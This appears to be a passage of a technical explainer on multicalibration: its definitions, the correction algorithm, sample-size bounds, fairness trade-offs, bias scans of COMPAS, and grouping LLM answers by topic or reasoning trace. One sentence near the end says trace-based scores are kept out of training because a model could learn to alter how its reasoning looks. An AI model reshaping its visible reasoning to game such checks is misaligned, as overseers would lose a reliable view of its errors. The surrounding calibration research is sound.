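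In the running example, the original judge estimates that 70% of any set of answers are correct, even if long answers make up 90% of the set and the true figure is 58%. A judge that assigns the true rates, 0.55 for long answers and 0.85 for short ones, would estimate 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 58%. It would also be right for every other mix of lengths, so nobody has to know the new mix when calibrating it.

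The general argument uses weights. For a case with features x, let w(x) be how common such cases are in the new population divided by how common they were in the old one. If the outcome rate for each x stays the same, then

new average bias = old average of (w(x) × residual).

In the example, w is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for long answers and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for short ones. The new average bias is 0.5 × 1.8 × (−0.15) + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.15 = −0.12, as before. If the average residual is zero within each group of cases that share a weight, the new bias is zero whatever the weights are. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a similar theorem for multicalibration. It also cites studies in which multicalibrated predictors matched or beat the standard approach of estimating the weights for each new population and reweighting the data.

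In a simulation by Linder and colleagues, standard methods became more biased as the shift grew, while the bias of a multicalibrated estimator stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias on real data, both in estimating employment across US states and in using a language model to classify political texts from four countries.

Similar evidence for multiaccuracy comes from medicine. Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition that requires only near-zero average bias in each subgroup. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash et al. simulated changes in place and time, as well as changes due to migration. Correcting the models for multiaccuracy reduced the mean error in subgroups of the new populations by 71.8% on average.

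The protection covers only the features used in calibration. A judge calibrated by length would still go wrong if the long answers changed from prose to code. Linder and colleagues therefore advise collecting calibration data that covers the main ways future populations may differ.

A single calibration is sometimes enough. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a system that estimates the prevalence of different kinds of content on an online platform. One calibration worked well for all countries because items with the same score had similar outcome rates in each country. The paper warns that this may not hold across subjects. For example, items with the same score could be AI-generated more often in art than in home decor.

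Multicalibration also doesn't protect against a change in the outcome rate among cases with the same features. Suppose evaluators replace the model under test with a weaker one that writes answers of the same length on the same topics. Fewer answers of each kind are now correct, so probabilities calibrated on the old model's answers are too high. The sensitivity and specificity correction can handle this change if the judge catches the new model's mistakes as often as it caught the old model's. But it can fail when the mix of lengths changes, because the judge may accept wrong answers more often when they are long. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) draws the same distinction for classifiers in general, where each way of estimating prevalence depends on its own assumption about what stays the same.

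*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested several training methods under changes in the outcome rate and found that the difference in average bias between demographic groups grew for every method. If the cases with each outcome look the same as before, scores should be corrected by shifting their log-odds by a constant. When the outcome rate in a subgroup falls from 55% to 40%, for instance, a score of 0.55 should become 0.40 and 0.80 should become 0.69. If the rate changes by different amounts in different subgroups, each needs its own shift. Evaluators can't tell from the scores alone which kind of change has occurred, so they need some labels from the new population.

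## What multicalibration guarantees

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multiaccuracy and multicalibration, the conditions that can keep an average right when the mix of subgroups changes. The paper concerns discrimination and describes a lender's model that gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low chance of repaying a loan. The average prediction for the community can be correct even though the model underrates every member who would repay.

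### The two definitions

Both definitions require a collection of subgroups chosen in advance. The subgroups may overlap, so a single answer can be in the groups for long answers, medical answers and answers written by GPT-4.

A predictor is multiaccurate if, in every subgroup of the collection, the average residual lies between −α and +α, where α is a small tolerance. It is multicalibrated if it is calibrated in every subgroup. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*, give the exact form in one line, which in words is

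outcome rate among cases in subgroup S with prediction v = v, for every S in the collection and every v.

Multiaccuracy checks one average per subgroup, while multicalibration checks one per cell, meaning each score within each subgroup. No real predictor satisfies multicalibration exactly, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow a gap of up to α in each cell. They also exempt a fraction α of each subgroup, because some scores occur too rarely to check.

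Suppose a judge gives half of all long answers a score of 0.35 and the other half 0.75, but 55% of the answers in each half are correct. The average residuals for the two halves are +0.20 and −0.20, so the average over all long answers is zero and the judge is multiaccurate for length. It isn't multicalibrated, because each score differs from the actual rate of correct answers by 0.20.

Multiaccuracy is much cheaper, though. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, point out that ordinary regression on the subgroup labels achieves it. They also propose conditions between the two. The simplest adds one more check per subgroup, that the average of prediction × residual is also near zero. For the judge above, this average is

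0.5 × 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.75 × (−0.20) = −0.04,

so the check catches the error. Gopalan and colleagues prove that predictions that pass it can't be too extreme within a subgroup, in the sense that their mean square can't exceed the mean square of the true probabilities by more than a small tolerance. More complicated patterns can still get through, such as scores that are too high at both ends of the range and too low in the middle.

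Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, credit calibration to a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. Dawid imagined a forecaster who gives a probability every day and a second person who selects some of those days using only what was known beforehand, such as "days that follow a wet day". He showed that a forecaster with consistent beliefs must expect to be calibrated on the selected days as well as on all days. Multicalibration applies the same test to each selection in a fixed collection.

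### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that turns any predictor into a multicalibrated one. A common version works as follows:

1. For every cell, compute its share of all cases and its mean residual.
2. Pick the cell with the largest value of share × (mean residual)².
3. Add the mean residual to every prediction in that cell, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
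4. Recompute the cells and repeat, until no cell's value exceeds a chosen threshold.

Each round lowers the Brier score by exactly the value computed in step 2, or by more if step 3 cuts anything off. The draft textbook *Uncertain* proves this for ordinary calibration, and the argument for subgroups is the same. Let r be the residual of a case in the chosen cell, and let m be the cell's mean residual. Adding m to the prediction changes the residual to r − m, so the cell's mean squared residual becomes

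mean of (r − m)² = mean of r² − 2m × (mean of r) + m² = mean of r² − m².

The last step holds because the mean of r is m. Predictions outside the cell don't change, so the Brier score over all cases falls by the cell's share of cases times m². Cutting off a prediction at 0 or 1 moves it closer to the outcome, which can only lower the score further.

The algorithm must eventually stop, because every round lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount and the score can't go below zero. If that amount is 0.001, a predictor that starts with a score of 0.21 needs at most 210 rounds. Because subgroups overlap, a correction to the medical answers can spoil an earlier correction to the long ones, and the algorithm may have to return to a cell it has already fixed. Each repeat correction also lowers the Brier score, so the limit on rounds still holds.

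In the running example, the judge scores all 1,000 answers 0.70, while 55% of the 500 long answers and 85% of the 500 short ones are correct. The collection consists of all answers, long answers and short answers. At the start, the cell with all the answers has a mean residual of zero and a value of zero. The long and short cells each have a value of 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125, so either can go first.

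| Round | Score for long answers | Score for short answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.21000 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.19875 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.18750 |

After two rounds, every cell's mean residual is zero, so the algorithm stops. The total improvement is 0.0225, which equals the whole grouping loss if length is the only feature that matters.

The short answers didn't need to be in the collection. Once the long answers move to 0.55, the only answers left at 0.70 are short, so the check on all answers reveals their error. In general, a predictor that is exactly calibrated on the whole pool and on a subgroup is also calibrated on everything outside that subgroup.

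The correction barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any set of predictors can be used to build a multicalibrated one whose mean squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is less than 6α above that of the best predictor in the set. They also prove that when calibrating changes a predictor's scores a lot, the new scores are more accurate by about the size of the change.

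All this assumes that researchers know the true mean residuals, but in practice they estimate them from a limited number of labelled cases. If a cell has ten answers and 0.70 is the right probability for all of them, the measured mean residual will typically be off by about 0.145, nearly as large as the real error in the example. The algorithm would then move the forecasts away from 0.70, which would lower the Brier score on those ten answers but raise it on new ones. The later cells also depend on the earlier corrections, so researchers can't list the averages they need before looking at the data. Drawing fresh labels for every round would solve this but would be expensive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead reuse one sample and restrict what the algorithm learns from it. The algorithm submits its current average for a cell and gets a noisy estimate of the outcome rate only if that average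 is clearly wrong.

### The choice of subgroups decides the result

Take a different set of 1,000 answers, with 250 in each combination of length and type. The judge again scores everything 0.70. These are the true rates:

| | Code | Prose | Code and prose together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Short | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Long and short together | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Long answers, short answers, code and prose are each correct 70% of the time. If the collection contains these four subgroups, the judge is perfectly multicalibrated and the algorithm stops before its first round. But every score is still off by 0.15, as in the running example.

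Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe the same pattern in yes-or-no decisions. In their example, a classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it looks fair on both, although it rejects every black woman. They call this fairness gerrymandering. They studied acceptance rates and false-positive rates rather than calibration, but the arithmetic is the same. They also found such violations in classifiers trained on real data with standard methods, so the pattern can arise without anyone intending it.

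Adding the four combinations of length and type to the collection fixes the errors in the example. Each of the four corrections lowers the Brier score by 0.25 × 0.15² = 0.005625, which brings it from 0.21 to 0.1875. Adding only long code would also be enough. Once long code is corrected to 0.85, long prose is the only group of long answers still at 0.70, so the check on long answers shows an error of −0.15. Correcting that and then short code leaves only short prose at 0.70, where its error can be detected too. Adding one subgroup can therefore expose errors in several others, but someone has to think of including it.

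Multicalibration can't cover every possible subgroup, because the answers the judge got wrong are also a subgroup, and every imperfect judge fails on it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider an auditor who finds, after the outcomes are in, a set of people who did better than predicted. The model may have overlooked something about them, or they may just have been lucky. The paper therefore requires calibration on every set that a simple enough rule, such as a combination of four features or a small decision tree, could have picked out beforehand. A random list of people doesn't qualify, because the only way to describe it is to name everyone on it.

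Adding subgroups doesn't always lower the Brier score. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, for algorithms like the one above, extra subgroups can help only if they carry information about the predictor's errors that the existing ones don't. For example, splitting the long answers by whether their word count is odd or even would add cells, and therefore noise, without revealing anything about those errors.

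### Finding a bad subgroup is as hard as learning

With a list of ten subgroups, a computer can check every cell. But 40 yes-or-no features produce about a trillion subgroups, because there are 2^40 ways to choose which features a case must have. Kearns and colleagues note that the main obstacle is the time it takes to search these subgroups rather than the amount of data, since the number of cases needed to estimate all the averages grows only in proportion to the number of features.

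Searching for miscalibrated subgroups is a learning problem. The learner takes each case's residual as its label and looks for a simple rule that picks out cases with mostly positive or mostly negative labels, which form a miscalibrated subgroup. In the example with code and prose, a learner limited to one feature finds nothing, because the average residual is zero on both sides of every split, but a learner that can combine two features identifies long code as a miscalibrated subgroup.

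Computer scientists call this task weak agnostic learning. It is "agnostic" because no rule has to fit the labels well, and "weak" because the learner only has to do somewhat better than chance whenever some permitted rule does clearly better than chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an efficient weak agnostic learner can be used to achieve multicalibration efficiently. The returned rule doesn't have to be one of the subgroups in the collection, since any rule that correlates with the residuals shows which way to move the predictions.

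They also prove the converse, that someone with a fast method for multicalibration could use it to solve a learning problem by treating the problem's labels as outcomes and its permitted rules as subgroups. If one of those rules correlates with the labels, a multicalibrated predictor has to reflect that correlation, so rounding its predictions to yes or no gives a rule that beats chance. Kearns and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for checking acceptance rates and false-positive rates.

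Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues show that, under standard complexity assumptions, no algorithm can always find an unfair subgroup in a reasonable time, even when the subgroups are only combinations of yes-or-no features. But the worst case may be rare. Methods such as boosting and logistic regression often learn well on real data despite similar worst-case results, and the equivalence means that a method that learns well on a dataset can also search it for bad subgroups. Kearns and colleagues searched a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes using plain linear regression, which worked well enough to train classifiers with roughly equal false-positive rates across the subgroups.

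A search that finds no miscalibrated subgroup may have missed one because its method was too weak, even if it had the right features.

### How many labels it takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) showed that a learner needs about ε^−3 labelled cases in the worst case to bring multicalibration error below ε, and that a suitable algorithm needs no more than that. The error here is the largest value, across subgroups, of a subgroup's ECE multiplied by its share of all cases. Ordinary calibration needs only about ε^−2 cases, because it can be achieved by estimating the average outcome and predicting it for every case.

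| Permitted error ε | ε^−2 | ε^−3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only the growth from row to row is meaningful, because the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many labels for ordinary calibration and eight times as many for multicalibration.

The proof constructs a hard case with roughly 1/ε different kinds of input. It chooses the subgroups so that a multicalibrated predictor must estimate the outcome's probability to within about ε for nearly every kind. Estimating one probability that precisely takes about ε^−2 labels, so doing it for 1/ε kinds takes about ε^−3. The hard case is simple, with inputs that lie on a line and an outcome probability that rises along it. In the abstract of a talk for UMass Amherst's *Research in the AI Era Seminar*, Roth says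 that he and his co-authors wrote the paper with AI assistance.

Earlier methods needed far more data. The 2017 algorithm needed about ε^−7 cases, converted to the same measure, and in late 2025 Hu and colleagues wrote that the existing efficient methods needed ε^−10 or more. The methods that reach ε^−3 produce randomized predictors, which can give the same case a different probability each time. A company that uses a score to accept or reject answers may not want the score to vary this way.

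The ε^−3 requirement applies when the number of subgroups grows as the permitted error shrinks. Most evaluators have a fixed list of subgroups, for which the requirement goes back to ε^−2, multiplied by the number of different membership patterns. A pattern is one combination of subgroups that a case can belong to, and the learner can estimate the average outcome for each. Ten overlapping subgroups can produce up to 1,024 patterns, while 39 topics that don't overlap produce at most 40, including the pattern for cases that belong to none.

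More detailed predictions require more samples. Collina and colleagues give the requirement for k possible outcomes as about ε^−(k+1), so a judge that predicts a win, a loss or a tie needs about ε^−4 samples. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors that give several properties of a numerical outcome, such as its average and variance. Predicting k properties requires about ε^−(k+2) samples, so a judge that predicts both the average human rating of an answer and how much raters will disagree would need about ε^−4.

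A predictor cannot, in general, be multicalibrated for variance alone. Lu and colleagues give the example of two equally common cases, one whose outcome is always 1 and another whose outcome is always 2. Each case has zero variance, but a predictor that predicts zero for both is wrong about the two together, which have a variance of 0.25. If it also predicts the averages, the two cases have different predictions and are no longer grouped together, so zero variance is correct for each.

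A weaker guarantee can also require fewer labels. Collina and colleagues point out that a score often matters only through the decision it leads to. If a company accepts, reviews or rejects each answer according to its score, it can require only that the average residual be near zero for each decision in each subgroup. With twenty subgroups, that makes 60 checks, however finely the scores vary. The number of labels grows as ε^−2 times the logarithm of the number of checks. The scores could still be wrong at particular levels, but within each subgroup the errors would roughly cancel for each decision.

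### Small subgroups

The precision of the guarantee depends on the size of the subgroup. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, the share of a subgroup times its ECE must stay below ε, so the ECE itself may be as large as ε divided by the share. Fedorova and colleagues use a similar rule for the squared error. They allow a mean squared gap between score and outcome rate of up to α divided by the share. With both tolerances set at 0.01, the limits are:

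| Subgroup's share of cases | Largest permitted ECE | Largest permitted gap under the squared rule (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No probability can be off by more than 1, so a subgroup with 1% of the cases gets no protection. A judge could give every Welsh answer a 0.99 probability of being correct when all of them are wrong, and still satisfy the definition if Welsh answers made up 1% of the test set.

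The squared rule allows larger errors than α might suggest, even in large subgroups. In the example with code and prose, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the cases, so with α set at 0.01, the limit on its squared error is 0.04. Each combination's squared error is 0.15² = 0.0225, so an evaluator who included all four would still correct none of them. In the running example, the long and short answers each make up half of the cases, so the limit is 0.02, and the same error of 0.15 is just large enough to trigger a correction.

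These limits also bound the losses from decisions based on the scores. Collina and colleagues prove that if the ECE is at most ε and payoffs run from 0 to 1, a person who treats the scores as true probabilities loses at most 2ε compared with the best rule based on the scores alone. For a subgroup with 5% of the cases and an ECE of 0.20, the loss could therefore be as much as 0.40.

Theorists divide the tolerance by the subgroup's share because a random sample contains too few cases from a small subgroup to measure its error precisely. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead define multicalibration with the same tolerance for every subgroup, but their algorithm covers only subgroups above a minimum size. In their bound, lowering that minimum from 10% of the population to 1% takes about 32 times as many labels.

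Lowering the overall tolerance, ε, is an inefficient way to protect a small subgroup. Keeping the ECE below 0.05 in a subgroup with 1% of the cases would require lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0005. That would also require an ECE below 0.001 in a subgroup with half of the cases, which hardly anyone needs, and in the worst case would take about 8,000 times as many labels.

### What does not follow

A multicalibrated score can still be wrong for an individual case. After the correction in the running example, the judge is calibrated for long answers, but it still overrates the long code and underrates the long prose. Its scores also don't show which of two long answers is better.

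For many forecasts, the right probability for the individual event is unclear. Collina and colleagues give the example of whether JD Vance will win the 2028 US presidential election. The election will happen once, so there is no frequency to compare a forecast with. It belongs to many sets of similar events, such as elections with a sitting vice president or elections after a one-term gap in a presidency, and each set may give a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be right on average in each chosen set, which can be checked against data, without requiring a correct probability for the single event.

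Multicalibration doesn't guarantee equal error rates either, and it often rules them out. Suppose a company accepts answers that score at least 0.70. The uncorrected judge gives every answer 0.70, so the company accepts them all. After the correction, it rejects all the long answers, including the 275 correct ones, and accepts all the short answers, including the 75 wrong ones. The share of correct answers it rejects rises from zero to 100% for long answers and stays at zero for short ones, even though the scores are more accurate than before.

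Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that this conflict is general. Unless two groups have equal outcome rates or the predictions are always certain and right, no predictor can meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated in each group, the average score for cases where the event happens is the same in both groups, and the average score for cases where it doesn't happen is also the same in both.

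Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the conflict with rain. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the mayor of the first city complains that the forecast was 80% on its dry days but only 20% on the second city's. The researchers reply that nobody could have told the dry days from the wet ones beforehand, so the difference isn't a sign of unfair treatment. They accept that a society may want equal error rates anyway in some settings, such as lending to people whose incomes reflect past discrimination, but it then has to give up some calibration.

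Multicalibration guarantees nothing for subgroups outside the collection, though their calibration sometimes improves too. When Fedorova and colleagues adjusted a predictor using only subgroups based on a model's written reasoning, its calibration across topics also improved substantially. The errors apparently had more to do with how the model reasoned than with the subject. But in the example with code and prose, calibrating on length and type separately leaves long code as miscalibrated as before.

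The guarantee also covers only the recorded outcome. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration doesn't address unfairness in the data itself. If human raters mistake length for quality, a judge multicalibrated against their choices will predict the mistake accurately in every subgroup, and checking it against the same raters will reveal no error.

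## Finding the subgroups

Multicalibration requires calibration only within a specified collection of subgroups, so an audit's results depend on how the auditor builds that collection. Methods for building it differ mainly in how much the auditor has to know beforehand. In the simplest method, the auditor names every subgroup. In the most open-ended, an algorithm is given only the cases, predictions and outcomes, and searches for groups of cases where the predictions are too high or too low on average.

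### Named attributes

The auditor starts from a table with one column for each recorded attribute, such as topic, answer length, language, source model or time horizon. For each attribute, the auditor groups the cases by value and averages the residuals in each group to get a signed error. If a group has enough cases, the auditor can also draw a reliability diagram for it. The results are easy to read, and a short list of subgroups produces few false alarms.

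This method misses anything that nobody recorded, or that nobody thought to check. One example is COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. After the news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, other analysts also compared defendants by race. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, searched ProPublica's data without choosing the subgroup in advance. They found no significant over- or under-prediction by race, but they did find large errors by number of prior offences, age and sex. (ProPublica's complaint was about unequal error rates, which is a different measure, so both findings can be true.)

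### Combinations of named attributes

Zhang and Neill used a method called a bias scan. The auditor still supplies the attributes, but an algorithm chooses how to combine them. If a subgroup can include any set of values for each attribute, four attributes with five values each define about 920,000 subgroups. A fifth such attribute raises the number to almost 29 million, too many to check one by one.

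The scan needs a way to compare subgroups of different sizes. It supposes that the true odds in a subgroup are q times the predicted odds. A q above 1 means that the predictions are too low, and a q below 1 means that they are too high. The score measures how much better the outcomes fit the adjusted odds than the original ones, using the best q for that subgroup:

score = (number of cases with outcome 1) × ln q − sum over cases of ln(1 − p + q × p).

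In the running example, the judge overrates the long answers, for which the best q is 0.52 and the score is 24.9. It underrates the short answers, for which the best q is 2.43 and the score is 30.5. For all 1,000 answers together, the best q is 1 and the score is zero. The score grows with both the number of cases and the size of the error, so with a tenth as many answers the two subgroups would score only 2.5 and 3.1.

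The scan searches for the subgroup with the highest score by changing one attribute at a time. It finds the best set of values for that attribute while holding the chosen values of the others fixed. This step is quick because the scan can rank the values and skip most of the possible sets. The scan then moves to the next attribute, and stops when no change raises the score.

This search can get stuck. The judge described earlier underrates long code and short prose by 0.15 and overrates short code and long prose by the same amount. If the scan starts from all the answers, narrowing to a single length or type gains nothing. But if it starts from code, it immediately finds that long code is underrated. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) describes a version that, for this reason, restarts many times from random subgroups.

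That version also restricts q to either values above 1 or values below 1, so each run searches for errors in only one direction. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023), which adapts the scan to subgroups of a protected class, likewise requires the auditor to set the direction. An auditor looking for errors that cancel therefore has to run the scan once in each direction.

The COMPAS data shows what the scan can find. Zhang and Neill first converted the ten COMPAS risk groups into probabilities by fitting a logistic regression with a separate term for each group. This makes each group's prediction equal its actual reoffending rate, so on these 6,172 defendants the average bias was zero and the reliability diagram was perfect by construction. Any subgroup errors had to cancel. The scan found two large ones, and after the researchers added the number of prior offences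 to the model, it found two more:

| Defendants | Number | Predicted | Reoffended | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than five prior offences | 1,215 | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| No prior offences | 2,085 | 38% | 29% | −9 points |
| Men under 25 (second model) | 1,101 | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Women charged with misdemeanors, in five of the ten risk groups (second model) | 202 | 38% | 21% | −17 points |

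Chance probably helped to pick the last subgroup, which consists of risk groups 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10, because there is no obvious reason why the error should skip the groups in between. Zhang and Neill limit such oddities by penalizing complicated definitions. Without the penalty, the two subgroups in the second model involved four and five attributes. With it, they involved two and three, and their scores fell only from 28.6 to 24.5 and from 17.0 to 16.0. In tests on several datasets, the significant subgroups had errors in the same direction on held-out data, though the errors were smaller.

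The scan is most useful when an error is spread thinly over related subgroups. In simulations, Zhang and Neill raised the true log-odds by 1.5 for 100 cases and compared the scan with a lasso regression on the residuals, which tries every combination of attributes and keeps the strongest. The lasso detected the error more often than the scan when all 100 cases shared one combination of two or three values. When the cases were spread over several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%. Decision trees, which the correction method MCGrad uses for its search, can also combine attributes, but they split the data step by step and may divide a biased subgroup.

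A scan with a single q per subgroup can't detect predictions that are too extreme. In a consumer loan dataset, Zhang and Neill found a subgroup whose predicted and actual rates of serious late payment were both 61%. The predictions were too high for risky borrowers and too low for safe ones, so the errors cancelled out on average. They found this subgroup only with a modified score that detects more misclassifications than the predictions imply.

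### Groups built from text

A bias scan needs data columns to define subgroups, and a prompt with an answer has few of them. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) proposed two ways to create some. They wanted to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, and worried that a predictor calibrated overall could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals.

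One way to find subgroups is to cluster the questions, which only requires the auditor to supply their text. A text encoder turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Detommaso and colleagues compressed each embedding to 20 numbers and appended the model's confidence in its answer. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clouds and gives each question a probability of belonging to each cloud. They chose the number of clouds using a standard criterion that penalizes extra ones.

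Such clusters can closely match recognizable topics. Fedorova and colleagues built their 39 MMLU "topics" this way, using only the questions and answer choices. One cluster contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 college chemistry questions. About 38% of the questions belonged to more than one cluster. The researchers labelled each cluster by looking at its most distinctive words and some typical questions.

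The other way is self-annotation, in which a language model answers questions about each prompt, such as whether it is about mathematics, whether it is ambiguous, or whether it needs high-school knowledge. Each "yes" puts the prompt in a group. Detommaso and colleagues had a model read sample questions and design a classification with 23 categories, from algebra to common misconceptions. The model then assigned each question to the most likely categories. These groups have names, and adding one takes only another question. But every new prompt needs extra model calls before it can be scored, and a weak model may label prompts badly.

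To test self-annotation, the researchers let the model assign MMLU questions to topics, corrected the confidence scores using those groups, and then checked calibration on the dataset's own topics. These are the mean squared gaps between score and outcome rate within some of the 16 topics, averaged over four language models:

| Topic | No correction | One Platt-style curve for all | Correction using annotated groups |
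|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Medicine | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Mathematics | 0.159 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Security | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.024 |
| Social sciences | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Religion | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| Mean of all 16 topics | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.023 |

Using the groups gave lower error than the single curve in all 16 topics, and Detommaso and colleagues conclude that the groups helped substantially. But the single curve, which ignores the groups, accounted for about 94% of the total reduction in error from the uncorrected scores. These models, all from 2023 or earlier, were so badly calibrated overall that most of the error was shared across topics. The groups made a clear difference in only a few subjects, such as security.

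Both methods group prompts by topic, which may have little to do with where the errors are. If a judge overrates long legal answers and underrates short ones, a cluster of legal questions will contain both errors, and they will cancel in the cluster's average.

Clustering can also use the representations inside the model being checked. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, group texts by the hidden state in the last layer of a transformer, and group cases in tree-based models by the branches they follow. They fit a separate correction for each cluster, and limit how far it can differ from a global correction, especially when the cluster is small. The improvements over global correction were larger and more consistent on tabular data than on images or text. They don't claim multicalibration, because they offer no guarantee for subgroups other than their clusters.

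When clusters overlap, it may be impossible to tell which one a case came from. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) proves that a predictor can still be calibrated for such clusters. Its method keeps the predictions calibrated for every plausible clustering at once, and the total calibration error over T predictions grows in proportion to T^(1/2). The more obvious approach, finding the clusters and then calibrating within each, requires them to be well separated, and its error grows in proportion to T^(2/3). Over a million predictions, that is 1,000 for the paper's method and 10,000 for the obvious approach, leaving out constants.

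### Groups built from reasoning traces

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Fedorova and colleagues use this text, called a reasoning trace, to group cases by how the model reached its answer instead of by subject. In the computer-security example, this split revealed two large errors in a band that looked calibrated.

The auditor writes yes-or-no questions about the trace, and a second language model answers them from the trace alone. Fedorova and colleagues used ten. They gave these answers for 14,609 traces by Qwen3-8B:

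| The trace... | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Expresses uncertainty about the answer or a fact it depends on | 53% |
| Rules out at least one answer for a stated reason | 51% |
| Treats two or more answers as plausible, with reasons for each | 45% |
| Retracts or revises an earlier step | 27% |
| Checks a key step independently | 17% |
| States high confidence | 3% |

The remaining four questions are whether the trace contains an admission of guessing, a complaint about the question, an unresolved contradiction, or a firm answer despite unresolved doubts. The groups overlap because one trace can both express doubt and revise a step.

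The researchers tested these groups on four benchmarks: the multiple-choice exams MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and two sets of short trivia questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. In each case they started with Qwen3-8B's estimate of the probability that its own answer was correct. They corrected it with different collections of subgroups and measured the Brier score on held-out questions:

| Subgroups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
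|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one correction for all) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Traces | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and traces | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding traces to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

On the first three benchmarks, the trace groups did better than the topic groups, and adding topics to the trace groups made almost no difference. But on PopQA, where Qwen3-8B answered only 21% of the questions correctly, the subject of a question predicted the errors better than the style of reasoning did.

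Trace groups alone also improved calibration within topics, but the amount varied by benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, the mean squared calibration error within topics was 0.027 after a single correction for all cases, 0.018 after correction by trace group and 0.015 after correction by topic, so the trace groups achieved three quarters of the improvement that the topic groups did. The share was a little over 60% on TriviaQA and less than 30% on PopQA. On MMLU, the average error hardly changed, but the error in the worst topic fell from 0.061 to 0.029.

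If the errors depend more on how the model reasoned than on the subject, a correction based on traces should also carry over to new kinds of questions. Fedorova and colleagues found that trace-based corrections carried over better than topic-based ones. They fitted corrections on each benchmark and applied them to the other three. Adding trace groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score in all twelve cases, and using trace groups alone lowered it further in eleven. From MMLU to TriviaQA, for example, correcting by topic lowered the Brier score from 0.294 to 0.272, while correcting by trace lowered it to 0.184.

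A correction fitted on one dataset does not always work on another, however. One fitted on PopQA, where most answers are wrong, made the scores on MMLU worse because 83% of the answers there are right. The Brier score rose from 0.233 to 0.432 with topic groups and to 0.240 with trace groups.

The quality of the labels matters too. When the traces were labeled with Qwen3-4B instead of the much larger Gemma 4 31B used for the results above, adding trace groups lowered the Brier score on MMLU only from 0.127 to 0.124. Measuring the length of the trace and counting phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think" takes less compute because it needs no second model. This gave about 60% of the improvement from the ten questions on the first three benchmarks, but only about a fifth on PopQA.

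The questions also have to suit the outcome. In another test, which was close to how developers use AI judges, Qwen3-8B judged whether other models' responses were unsafe, and human labels served as the outcome. Adding the ten general questions to the topic groups lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Adding five more questions about safety reasoning, such as whether the trace described a concrete way the response could cause harm, lowered it to 0.102, but calibration in the worst topic got worse.

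These groups don't depend on the trace being an honest account of how the model reached its answer. If a model wrote with unusual confidence when it was guessing, a question about confidence would still identify those answers. The method needs a visible trace, and it can't find errors that leave no sign in the text or whose signs none of the questions cover. Fedorova and colleagues keep the scores out of training because rewarding a model for them could teach it to change how its reasoning looks.

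### Search without names

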